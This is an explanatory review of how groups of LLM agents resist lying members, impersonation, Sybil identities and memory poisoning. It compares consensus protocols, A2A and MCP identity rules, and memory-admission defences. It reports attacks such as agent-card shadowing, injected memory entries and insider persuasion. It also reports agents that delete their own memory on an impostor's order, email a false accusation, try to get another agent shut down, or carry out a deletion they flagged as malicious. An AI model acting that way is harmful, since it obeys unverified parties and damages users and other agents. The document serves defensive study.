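On 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs scored 71%. Jo compares this with 64% for leader-based voting with a two-thirds quorum and 50% with a simple majority. These comparisons favour DecentLLMs because Jo assumed that the leader always proposed the lowest-ranked answer that could still win enough votes, rather than running the rival protocols on the questions. A real leader would sometimes propose the best answer. The evaluators were also more capable models than the workers, and Jo doesn't report what the evaluators would have scored by answering the questions themselves.

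The speed advantage is easier to accept. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds regardless of how many agents were bad, while the delay in simulated leader-based protocols grew with each consecutive bad leader.

### SAC: each receiver scores its neighbours

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, object to both designs. They argue that CP-WBFT trusts bad agents to report their confidence honestly. They also consider DecentLLMs brittle when the evaluators' scores vary widely, which Jo concedes. (They call its rule a geometric mean, but that would be a much worse rule, since one zero would reduce the whole score to zero.)

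In SAC, an agent uses only the scores it has worked out itself. It first answers the question and scores its own answer. Each round then has four steps.

1. Every agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent scores the answers it receives from 0 to 1. The prompt instructs the model to solve the problem independently and then compare.
3. Each agent looks at the neighbours it scored below itself and discards up to F of them, starting with the lowest.
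4. Each agent revises its answer after reading the remaining ones, listed from the highest score to the lowest. It may keep its own answer if it believes that answer is correct.

Suppose F is 2 and an agent scores its own answer 0.70 and its six neighbours' answers 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10. Three are below 0.70, so it discards the two lowest and keeps the one with 0.60. A trimming filter would also remove the highest values, because a high value reported by another agent may be a lie. SAC can keep high scores because the receiver assigned them.

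The method relies heavily on the agent's score for its own answer. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one. Conversely, an agent that scores its own answer below all its neighbours' answers discards none of them, including the adversary's.

SAC also needs many more model calls than a vote. Each of n agents makes one call for its first answer and two in each of T rounds, one to score and one to revise, for a total of n(1 + 2T). With three rounds, seven agents make 49 calls, compared with seven for a simple vote. Lee and colleagues used six rounds in their tests, or 91 calls per question. Agents can work in parallel, so with three rounds the user waits for seven calls in sequence. Having more neighbours makes the prompts longer but doesn't add calls, because one scoring call covers all the answers an agent receives.

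### Which networks are robust enough

If every agent discards up to F neighbours, a sparse network may become disconnected. Lee and colleagues therefore require the network to be r-robust, meaning that for any two non-empty groups of agents with no members in common, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. This rules out two groups that both hear too little from outside to change their answers.

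SAC requires an (F + 1)-robust network in which no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. Each agent then has at least one neighbour left after discarding F of them, and at least one agent's information can always reach all the others. A fully connected network of seven agents is 4-robust, so F can be 3.

A group that communicates only through an orchestrator fails this test too. If two outer agents are each treated as a group, each has only one outside neighbour, the orchestrator, so the network is only 1-robust and F must be 0. Such conditions are also useful outside SAC. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* reports that a classical filter improved agreement among language-model agents on incomplete networks that met a condition of this type.

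Lee and colleagues show that, under these conditions, a reliable agent never keeps an answer that it scored below all the reliable agents' answers. But if a false answer gets a high score, the agent keeps it.

### The test against a lying agent

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven, made up of four strong honest agents, two weak honest ones and one adversary. They set F to 3 because they counted the weak agents as Byzantine too. The adversary always reported a confidence of 1.0 and sent a weak model's answer to a different question.

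The questions were 100 competition problems from MATH and 30 everyday reasoning questions from Commonsense170k. For MATH, the strong model was GPT-4o-mini and the weak model was GPT-3.5-turbo. The commonsense questions used GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The agents were tested in three kinds of network: fully connected, random, and sparse, with the fewest links that still give maximum robustness. The table gives the average accuracy of all seven agents before and after six rounds, and how often the majority of the honest agents was right at the end.

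| Questions and network | CP-WBFT, all agents | SAC, all agents | CP-WBFT, honest majority | SAC, honest majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, sparse | 52.3% → 43.6% | 50.1% → 53.1% | 38.0% | 79.0% |
| MATH, fully connected | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| MATH, random | 52.6% → 35.1% | 53.3% → 55.0% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| Commonsense, sparse | 69.5% → 37.1% | 68.6% → 66.7% | 26.7% | 80.0% |
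| Commonsense, fully connected | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| Commonsense, random | 69.0% → 20.5% | 69.0% → 66.2% | 23.3% | 76.7% |

Under CP-WBFT, one lying agent greatly reduced the strong agents' accuracy, and they lost far more than the weak agents gained. The strong agents fell from 79–81% to 41–50% on MATH, and from 85% to 17% on the fully connected commonsense network. The weak agents rose from about 24% to between 42% and 58% on MATH, a larger gain than under SAC.

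The result for CP-WBFT is convincing even with only 30 commonsense questions, because the weakness follows directly from the protocol's rule when agents report their own confidence. An agent that runs the probe on its own machine can report any value it likes. If a trusted operator hosted all the models, it could read their hidden states itself, and an agent could not simply claim a confidence of 1.0.

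The result for SAC is weaker evidence. Lee and colleagues designed SAC, ran the comparison and chose an attack aimed at the rival method. SAC ignores reported confidence, so its agents only had to reject an answer to a different question, which must be one of the easiest lies to spot. Lee and colleagues acknowledge as limitations that they tested only one type of adversary and small groups of seven or nine agents. No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison, and Zheng and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

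SAC also prevented harm more than it improved answers. The strong agents were right on 77% to 81% of the MATH problems before any discussion, and the honest majority was right on 78% or 79% afterwards. A user who knew which agent was strong could have done about as well by asking it alone, with one call instead of 91. On the sparse network, the honest agents must often have ended with different answers, because the strong ones got 80% right and the weak ones 26%.

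Smaller models gained more from the discussion. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, strong agents running a small Qwen model started at 68% accuracy, and the honest majority reached 73% to 75%.

Lee and colleagues also tested a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students. Four honest agents faced three adversaries, one more than the classical bound allows in a group of seven. All four honest agents answered every question correctly before the discussion, so discussion could only lower their accuracy. It fell to 93% under SAC and 10% under CP-WBFT.

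### Answers that nobody can check

Lee and colleagues limit SAC to questions with objectively verifiable answers, such as the amount due on an invoice. Agents that have only the invoice and a poisoned notebook cannot verify whether a new bank account really belongs to the supplier. They can still score each other's arguments, but the scores will measure how plausible an argument sounds, and a careful forger may well get the highest. Scoring is even less useful when no answer is better than another, as in the number game that Berdoz and colleagues studied, so a group has to count votes or trim extreme values instead.

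Corrupted reasons are hard to filter out even when the verdict is sound. In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) tested attackers that voted with the honest agents but gave corrupted reasons. Their software converted each text into a point, with similar meanings close together, and accepted texts within 0.65 radians of a centre. Honest agents' explanations varied so much that a tenth were more than 0.99 radians from the centre, while the attackers' texts were typically 0.58 to 0.85 away. The filter could not exclude the attackers' texts without also excluding many honest ones, and 90% of the attacks designed to evade it passed.

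With the threshold set to reject 5% of honest texts, a filter that compared the wording directly caught 38% to 80% of the attacks, while the filter based on meaning caught at most 8%. Xu and colleagues also found that a stricter output format reduced the variation among honest agents twentyfold, after which the attacks stood out. The invoice agents might therefore do better to report their reasons in fixed fields than in free text. These fields could include the account number they checked and the document they found it in.

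The model doing the scoring also has to read the adversary's text. The geometric median in DecentLLMs protects against a minority of dishonest evaluators, but not against a persuasive answer that convinces the honest majority. In SAC, each agent reads a hostile answer once to score it and, if the answer survives the filter, again while revising its own. A text that misleads one agent may mislead them all if they run on the same model.

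Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuasion from Within* that an insider trained to persuade the other agents remained effective against existing Byzantine-resilience defences. Training the honest agents on examples of the attack largely removed the effect, but a defender needs suitable examples first. For some questions, a simpler precaution is to check the answer with a tool. A calculator gives the same invoice total however persuasively an agent argues for €480.

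## The case for proving identity first

Counting votes and scoring answers both depend on a known list of members. Lamport and colleagues assume that a general knows who sent him each message. Language-model agents often have weaker evidence of who sent a message, such as a name displayed above the text, and anyone who can post may be able to choose that name.

People who put identity first want the group to check three things before it votes: that each message comes from the agent it names, that each agent is distinct, so no party votes twice, and that someone authorised to do so gave each agent its vote. Without all three checks, five votes out of seven may not show that five distinct, authorised agents agree.

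### Claimed roles and copied names

The simplest impersonation takes no technical skill. An attacker adds a phrase to a request, such as "the finance director has approved this", and hopes that the agents believe it.

In *TAMAS*, Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested impersonation along with five other attacks. They built scenarios in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, each with four specialised agents. For each scenario, they wrote ten impersonation tasks in which a harmful request included a phrase attributing it to someone in authority. The agents had simulated tools, some of them harmful, and an attack succeeded if the agents carried out the harmful action. The researchers used a language model to judge the logs and software to check which tools the agents had called.

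The table gives average success rates across ten language models for three ways of organising the agents. It includes direct prompt injection, in which the attacker adds a malicious instruction to the user's request.

| How the agents work together | Impersonation | Range across models | Direct prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An orchestrator assigns the work | 78% | 44–90% | 82% |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 80% | 40–98% | 79% |
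| Agents hand work to one another | 82% | 52–94% | 68% |

Kavathekar and colleagues attribute the impersonation results largely to the agents' tendency to prioritise instructions from apparent authorities. The last column makes this less certain, because injected instructions worked nearly as well in two of the three arrangements. The agents may have carried out most of the instructions they received, whatever their apparent source. In one test, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as possibly malicious and then deleted them anyway. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also old by current standards, so newer models may resist better.

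By comparison, attacks by colluding agents succeeded in only 3% to 13% of tests on average. Those rates may understate the danger, since in several cases one of the colluding agents completed its harmful task but the other failed.

A copied name can be more convincing than a bare claim of identity. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents long-term memory, email, accounts on the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines. Over two weeks, twenty researchers used the agents and tried to break them.

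One researcher repeatedly asked an agent called Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash refused and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused again.

Still using the name Chris, the researcher opened a new private channel, where Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. This time Ash accepted the name. It began preparing to shut down its system and, when told to, deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher also renamed Ash and reassigned administrative access.

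Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, though this works only on platforms that have such an ID. Having ordinary code compare the IDs before a message reaches the model would probably be safer, because Ash compared them in one channel but not in the other.

A single exchange shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. It worked again after the two weeks were over, when a researcher posed as Chris in the same way and told Ash about an invented emergency involving a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its full contact list.

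### Lookalike agents and stolen credentials

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different companies find and contact one another. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that over 150 organisations support it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to tools and data. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation.

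An A2A agent advertises itself with an agent card, a file at a fixed place on a website that names the agent, lists its skills and gives the address where other agents should send work (specification.website, *A2A agent cards*). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes two attacks on these cards that the security company Palo Alto Networks identified. In "shadowing", the attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that work goes to the attacker. In "context poisoning", the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions or examples, which the client's language model then reads.

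A card can also claim skills that the agent doesn't have. Ghumare points out that A2A describes skills only by names, tags and examples, so a developer must either write the rules for choosing an agent or let a model choose. If the invoice group's orchestrator let a model choose an outside agent to check the supplier's bank account, a fraudster's agent could win the job with the most suitable description.

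An impostor using stolen credentials is harder to notice because the name and address are both right. MCP uses bearer tokens, strings of characters that give access to whoever presents them. Agents can leak these tokens by passing them on, and Ghumare warns that every agent in a chain can read credentials sent through it in messages.

### One owner with many votes

If the group admits new members, an attacker can join without posing as an existing one. Suppose the company lets outside agents vote on the invoice, and a fraudster enrols several under different names. All seven original agents are honest, and the protocol adjusts its quorum as the group grows.

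| False identities | Group size | Byzantine agents tolerated | Quorum | What the fraudster can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 | Nothing |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 7 | Vote, but the seven honest agents can still decide without them |
| 4 | 11 | 3 | 8 | Block every decision, because the honest agents have only seven votes |
| 15 | 22 | 7 | 15 | Approve the payment alone |

If the quorum stayed at five, five false identities would be enough to approve the payment.

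Douceur (2002) named this attack in *The Sybil Attack* and explained why it is hard to prevent. A computer on a network knows the others only through the messages they send. To test whether two names belong to two parties, it can give both a task that uses computing power, storage or bandwidth, and see whether both finish in time. But a party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can do the work of ρ members, rounded down to a whole number. A fraudster with fifteen times the computing power of the weakest honest agent could therefore pass as fifteen agents.

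Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If the group tests newcomers one after another, a single machine can pass under any number of names. Letting members vouch for newcomers has a similar weakness. If three endorsements are enough for admission, a party that already has three identities can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that, without a central authority to certify identities, the attack is always possible except under assumptions that are unrealistic for a large network.

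Language-model agents probably make the attack easier, since a new agent may be another prompt on the same model. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. That number alone does not show how many separate parties were behind them.

Signing each vote would not stop the fraudster, who can create a separate key for every name and produce fifteen genuine signatures. The agents would also be hard to catch plotting, because their one owner can instruct them in advance and they never need to talk to one another.

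### Signed cards, registries and the price of an identity

Signing messages protects an existing member from impersonation, as in the signed version of the generals problem. A2A applies the same idea to agent cards. In the procedure Ghumare describes, the publisher's software puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, and signs the result with a private key. The client's software puts the card it received into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if someone has changed the address on the card.

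Checking the signature stops a forger who alters a signed card, but not one who writes a new card and signs it with a different key. A client that accepted any key named in the card would accept the forger's key too. Ghumare therefore separates checking the signature from deciding whether to trust the organisation behind it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* leaves that decision to the operator, who has to choose which issuers to accept, how to obtain their keys and what to do when an issuer revokes a key or a card.

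A registry would solve most of this problem for the invoice group. The company would list its seven agents with a public key for each, and an employee would approve every addition. This would make the company the central authority that Douceur's argument requires. The registry would need strong protection, because anyone who could edit it could enrol fifteen agents with valid keys.

Agents from different companies have no obvious authority of this kind. A2A has no standard registry, according to Ghumare, so clients look for an agent's card at a fixed place on its website or in a catalogue that someone maintains. A group could charge for each identity instead, but a fee deters only attackers who expect to gain less than they pay. At €100 each, fifteen identities would cost €1,500, which is little to a fraudster who hopes to collect €40,000. Giving each approved company one vote would be better,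 provided that someone checks who owns the companies.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) shows how a convenient sign-up procedure can make identities easy to obtain. Under its *Authorization* specification (2026), a client application needs an ID to use with an authorization server, the service that issues access tokens. An operator can register the client in advance, or the client can use as its ID a web address where the server can read a description of it. The July 2026 version also still permits an older, deprecated method, in which a client sends a registration request and receives credentials in reply.

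A web address used as a client ID at least shows that the client's developer controls a site, but one site can hold many addresses. To limit votes, an authorization server would have to count sites or owners instead of IDs. MCP was not designed for voting, so this is a gap only for a group that treats an MCP client ID as proof of a separate voter.

### Credentials for one task

A thief can do less with a credential that expires quickly and covers only one task. The bank-details agent might receive a token that lets it read one supplier's record for ten minutes. Someone who stole the token could not use it to release a payment, or for anything at all after the ten minutes were up.

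MCP already limits where a token works. A client requesting a token must name the server where the token will be used, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. If the bank-details agent connects to a lookalike server by mistake, the thief receives a token that the company's payment server will refuse. The Model Context Protocol (2026) also forbids clients from reusing their own credentials with a different authorization server.

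MCP does less to tie permissions to one task. When a client needs more permissions, it requests the new ones together with all the ones it requested earlier. This avoids repeated interruptions, but over a long session a single token could end up covering everything the agent has done. A company that wanted a separate credential for each invoice would have to start a new authorization each time.

A2A comes closer, because an agent that needs permission in the middle of a task can pause and ask for it. According to Ghumare, the pause does not authorise anything by itself, and the agent must not assume that a credential obtained during one pause covers later messages on the same task. The credential should also travel over a separate channel so that other agents in the chain cannot read it.

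### What the two protocols require

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* relies on ordinary web security. Most of MCP's identity rules apply only if a developer chooses to use its authorization system.

| | A2A, version 1.0 | MCP, July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Required | Encryption in production; a check of the caller's credentials on every request, according to the requirements the server has declared | If authorization is in use: a token with every request over the web, and rejection of tokens issued for another server |
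| Recommended | Clients check the server's certificate | Web-based systems that support authorization follow the specification's rules; authorization servers identify themselves in their responses |
| Optional or left to the developer | Listing login methods on the card; signing the card; deciding what a verified caller may do | Authorization itself |

A2A requires a server to check every caller, but the check follows what the server has declared. Because the login methods on an agent's card are an optional field, it seems that an agent could declare no login requirement at all. In MCP, a client must compare the identity an authorization server sends with the one it expected. If the server sends no identity and has not announced that it will, the client continues without the comparison. The specification's maintainers expect to require servers to send their identity in a future version.

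A2A leaves a larger gap for consensus because it handles identity on the connection between two agents, not in the messages they send. If the orchestrator forwards the deliveries agent's vote, the recipient can verify that the orchestrator sent it but has no proof that the deliveries agent wrote it. The signature on an agent card does not help, because it covers only the card. The classical results for signed messages depend on signatures that can still be verified after a message is forwarded, so developers who want to rely on those results have to add message signatures themselves.

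Standards bodies have only begun to work on this. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Shapira and colleagues report that it names agent identity, authorization and security as priorities.

In the same month, *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026) appeared as a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It criticises existing A2A systems for revealing all of an agent's capabilities during discovery and for not verifying its identity cryptographically. It proposes a signed card that can disclose some fields and withhold others. The criticism about verification is a little too sweeping, since A2A already had an optional signature field. The draft was due to expire on 1 September 2026 and was not an adopted standard.

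### When a verified agent is hijacked

The main objection to putting identity first is Chu's point that a hijacked agent's messages still carry a genuine signature. Another case from Shapira and colleagues illustrates the problem. A researcher who was not Ash's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher could still edit the document.

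The researcher later added "holidays" on which Ash had to behave in particular ways. On one of them, Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down, so it sent a manipulative email to an agent called Flux. The researcher also added a list of banned members, and Ash removed people from the server when asked to enforce it. Nobody had to copy a name in this case, and verifying that the email came from Ash would not have shown Flux that it was an attack.

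Supporters of proving identity first can reply that impersonation is a way to hijack an agent. The false Chris gained control of Ash's files because nothing checked the account ID, and a reliable check would have prevented it. Proving identity also limits what a hijacker gains. In a closed group of seven with a quorum of five, an attacker must hijack three agents to block a quorum and five to form one. In an open group, the attacker can enrol new agents instead.

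Proof of identity also helps the company clean up after an attack. If every agent has its own key, the company can see which one signed the false messages, revoke that key and review everything else it signed. If all seven agents shared one key, the company would have to suspect all of them. *Card signing*, part of the documentation for the agent framework AG2, advises developers to keep the key for signing cards outside the program that serves the agent wherever possible. If the keys for signing votes were kept outside too, a hijacker could still make an agent cast false votes, but could not copy its key and keep signing after the company had regained control.

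This reply seems right but incomplete. For a company that runs all its own agents, a registry and separate keys cost little compared with a lost payment. But an attacker who hijacks one agent may not stay limited to one vote. Ash sent the link to its constitution to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to, so one document could have influenced two agents with valid identities. To prevent this, the company would also have to control who may change an agent's standing instructions, including any documents its memory links to.

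## The case for controlling what enters memory

Ash followed its "constitution" because a link to the document was in its memory. The seven invoice agents have the same weakness. If their notebook contains a false account number, they can all prove who they are, reach a quorum of five and still pay the fraudster.

Some researchers therefore want to protect the agents' memory itself, regardless of what the agents agree on. They propose rules for who may write to it, a record of where each entry came from, and a way to remove a false entry together with everything the agents derived from it.

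### Four stages in the life of an entry

An agent writes an entry, software stores it, the software retrieves it for a later task, and an agent acts on it. Something different can go wrong at each stage.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways agents write to memory. An agent may follow an instruction in a text to save something. It may also have a standing instruction to save whatever seems useful, which is probably why the reading agent copied the false account number. Many agents save a summary when a conversation grows too long, and some turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. Usually no software checks an entry before it is saved.

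Storing an entry can change its meaning. A summary might turn "the document claims that the supplier has a new account" into "the supplier has a new account". Retrieval favours entries that resemble the current task, so a false note about a supplier turns up just when that supplier's invoice arrives, and the agent may treat the note as fact.

Yang and colleagues tracked hostile texts through these stages in five memory systems. In each run, they added one hostile text to a tool's output during the agent's first task. The agent then did further ordinary tasks, each in a new session connected to the earlier ones only through memory. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna in runs where all the tasks came from one field, such as banking or travel.

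| Memory system | What it keeps | Runs in which it stored the hostile text | Later tasks in which it retrieved the text | Later tasks in which the agent obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 98% | 33% | 8% |
| Letta | Layers of memory, including a core that carries over between sessions | 99% | 65% | 15% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 61% | 57% | 8% |
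| Memora | Facts linked to full records of events | 98% | 86% | 20% |

Mem0 probably lost many of the texts because it keeps only the facts that a language model extracts from a session. Graphiti stored nearly all of them but retrieved them much less often. In one banking run, it stored the exact text, but the facts it returned omitted the hostile part.

When the agents retrieved a hostile text, they obeyed it less than a quarter of the time. This low rate is weak protection, because an attacker can improve the text. When Yang and colleagues had another model rewrite the texts using feedback from trial runs, the share of later tasks affected in Letta rose from 15% to 46%.

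### Poisoning memory through ordinary use

Early research assumed a powerful attacker. In AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, the attacker writes false records directly into an agent's memory, and the agent retrieves them when a later request contains a trigger the attacker chose. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) objected that attackers often lack this access.

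The MINJA attack requires only an ordinary user account on an agent that shares one memory across all its users. For example, an attacker asks questions that lead the agent to reason wrongly about one patient, and the agent saves that reasoning to guide later answers. When a doctor asks about that patient, the agent retrieves the saved reasoning and looks up someone else's records.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for shopping, health records and general questions. For each target, they mixed 10 or 15 attack questions with 30 to 50 unrelated questions from ordinary users. The agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attack questions on average and repeated it for 76.8% of later questions about the target.

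In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) retested the attack under conditions they considered more realistic. They gave a health-records agent six correct entries before the attack, two of them about the targeted patient. The table shows how often the attack then succeeded.

| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
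|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct entries | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| Six correct entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Correct entries about the same patient seem to have crowded out the false ones, which reappeared when the agent retrieved more entries. But the retest covered a single pair of patients and used only two to four attack questions, far fewer than the original. It shows that a few correct entries can defeat a small attack. Dong and colleagues had already found that the effect of a fuller memory varies. When they raised the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of health records but only from 98.9% to 97.8% for the shopping agent.

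Yang and colleagues also tested memories that already held about 50 earlier conversations. The agents then obeyed the hostile text in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But in 45% of the runs with Memora, they obeyed it in at least one task. The 45% figure matters more for the invoice group, because a fraudster needs only one payment.

Some attackers can corrupt an agent's memory without an account. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent false emails and calendar invitations to office assistants. One email gave a new address for a colleague, and when the user later asked the assistant to write to that colleague, it sent the message to the attacker. Across five memory designs and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the false messages, and the stored messages changed the agents' behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

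These assistants already remembered a simulated working week, which evidently did not protect them. Older entries may offer little protection against a message framed as an update, such as a notice of a new bank account, because the message explains why those entries no longer apply.

### Whether a useful memory has to be easy to poison

Dash and colleagues compared two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, in 3,240 test cases, running both on the same model with default settings. OpenClaw stored the attacker's content in 34% of cases on average and HERMES in 67%. Once stored, the content changed later behaviour in 17% of cases in OpenClaw and 65% in HERMES. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and then averaging gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

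HERMES saves information more readily than OpenClaw and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. The two differed most on false statements that looked like ordinary facts, which OpenClaw stored in 8% of cases and HERMES in 65%.

Dash and colleagues conclude that eager writing and retrieval help agents with long tasks but also help attackers. They measured only the attacks, so their claim about performance rests on what these designs are meant to do. Tests by Yang and colleagues partly support that claim. With about 50 earlier conversations in memory, A-MEM and Memora were best at answering questions about those conversations, and agents using these two systems also obeyed the hostile text most often. But agents using Graphiti completed the most tasks and rarely obeyed it, so a useful memory may not have to be as easy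 to poison as HERMES.

### One agent's memory and a shared notebook

Most of these experiments involved a single agent. In MINJA, many users share a memory, but only one agent reads it. Dash and colleagues excluded stores shared by several users. The invoice notebook adds a further risk because seven agents may act on an entry that one of them wrote.

*Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) describes an experiment closer to this case. Four agents had access to a scratch store that nobody had told them was shared, and within 20 steps they found and used one another's results. The agents wrote about as often when no other agent could see the store, so the experiment doesn't show that they meant to communicate. It also didn't test poisoning, but it does show that agents may act on another agent's entry without being told to.

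Giving each agent a private memory file does not remove the risk. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026), agents kept separate files but posted to common channels. A hostile message entered one agent's file, a scheduled task later loaded it, and the agent passed the content to another agent, which saved it too. The content spread along chains of three agents without any human action after the first message, even when the agents ran on different software.

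*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes MemClaw, a shared memory service with rules covering who may read an entry, which version is current, where the entry came from and how it may pass between agents. The evidence comes from the developers' tests of their own service. Few studies seem to have directly measured how poisoned entries spread through a store that several agents write to and read, so the figures for single agents can only suggest how the invoice group would fare.

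### Keeping a supplier record out of trusted memory

Zha and Wang propose a defence that would apply to the false account number. It keeps candidate entries in one store and trusted entries in another. Agents can propose candidates, but only the trusted store feeds into their later work. Ordinary software moves a candidate c to the trusted store according to a fixed rule:

Promote(c) = Schema(c) ∧ SourceAllowed(c) ∧ ScopeAllowed(c) ∧ Auth(c) ≤ A_max ∧ TTL(c) ≤ T_max.

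The symbol ∧ means "and", so a candidate entry must pass every test. It must have an approved format (Schema), come from a permitted source and apply only where allowed. Its authority and lifetime (TTL) must not exceed the set limits A_max and T_max. A language model can propose an entry but cannot approve it.

Suppose the reading agent finds the new account number in the remarks field of a document. The company allows this agent to write only candidates, and the agent's key proves who is writing. The software stores the number with its provenance (the agent, document, field and date).

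The account number has the right format, so it passes the first test. But the company accepts bank account details only from an employee who has called the supplier on a phone number already on file. The candidate fails this second test and stays out of trusted memory. When the forged invoice arrives, the agents find the old account in trusted memory, notice the mismatch and hold the payment. A note such as "pay this supplier into the new account from now on" would fail the first test, because trusted memory has no format for free-form instructions.

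The false number could also get in through a summary. To prevent this, the software labels everything an agent writes after reading untrusted material, and the agent cannot remove the label. If the reading agent includes the number in a weekly report on suppliers, the report carries the label too and has to pass the same tests.

Zha and Wang also restrict what an agent may do after it has read outside material. The agent can still summarise and analyse, but it needs approval for high-risk actions such as sending messages to other agents. If the company treated payments as high-risk too, agents that read invoices would need approval for every payment. It could avoid some of these approvals by having ordinary code compare account numbers and report only "match" or "no match", so that the paying agent never reads the invoice.

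They apply a stricter rule to files that define an agent's role or policies, which the agent cannot change at all while it is running. This rule would have stopped Ash from adding the link to its standing instructions.

Zha and Wang tested the defence on one agent framework. They report that it blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work, but they give no success rates or measurements of delay. They also prove that hostile content cannot pass from a stored file back into the model and then trigger a high-risk action. The proof assumes that software controls every relevant read and every high-risk action, and that labels survive from one session to the next. It doesn't cover a false account number that a trusted employee enters by mistake.

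### Judging the content of an entry

A fixed rule about sources cannot cover everything an agent might usefully remember, so other defences use a language model to judge each entry. Filters that look for hostile instructions work poorly here, because a false entry may contain none. In tests by Torres and colleagues, a filter based on ChatGPT detected 85% of messages containing orders but only 6% of those that politely stated false facts.

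Torres and colleagues built a filter specifically for memory, called AM-Sentry. In its middle setting, a language model scores an entry's usefulness (u), the reliability of its information (r), how clearly its source is known (o) and how risky its type is (t), each from 0 to 1. Ordinary code then calculates

U = 0.6u + 0.4r and V = t(1 − o),

and admits the entry if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6.

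The remark about the supplier's account would probably pass. The scoring guide gives contact information a type risk of 0.1 and plain facts 0, so V cannot exceed 0.1 even if the source is unknown. If the model rates the account number as essential but completely unreliable, U is 0.6. The formula treats instructions as dangerous and contact details as nearly harmless, although a changed account number can cost the company €40,000.

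The strictest setting should do better, because it rejects any entry that scores badly on its potential for misuse. A second model also checks whether the entry has manipulated the first model. This setting admitted an average of 15% of the poisoned entries with three of the four models, but with Llama 3.1 8B it admitted 77%. Adding another check at retrieval reduced the attacks' overall success rate to below 12% for the three stronger models and about 20% for Llama. Torres and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the defence, and they chose the weights by intuition.

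Sunil and colleagues found that a similar filter, which gave each entry a trust score between 0 and 1, can reject harmless entries or accept poisoned ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including harmless ones. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, and 54 of those 82 were poisoned. All 82 had the maximum score of 1, so a later check based on the same scores would have accepted them too. The filter failed even though it could compare answers with the known correct ones, which would not be available in normal use.

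For bank accounts, a source rule therefore seems much safer than a model's judgement. Model-based filters may be good enough for notes that cannot trigger a payment.

### Signed logs and agents that tell two stories

Provenance helps only if an attacker cannot rewrite it. Someone with access to the database might change the recorded source of the false account from "remarks field" to "confirmed by phone".

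An append-only log makes such a change visible. Each new record contains the writer's signature and a fingerprint of the record before it, a short code calculated from that record's full contents. If someone alters an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in the next record. To hide the mismatch, an attacker would have to recalculate all the later fingerprints and sign the altered records with the writers' keys. Even then, anyone who had kept a copy of the latest fingerprint would notice the change.

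Signed logs also expose an agent that gives different colleagues different versions of the same record. Suppose the company keeps two copies of the notebook, and the bank-details agent signs "account unchanged" as its twelfth record in one and "account changed" as its twelfth in the other. When the copies exchange records, the conflicting signatures expose the agent without a vote, as they exposed the traitorous commander.

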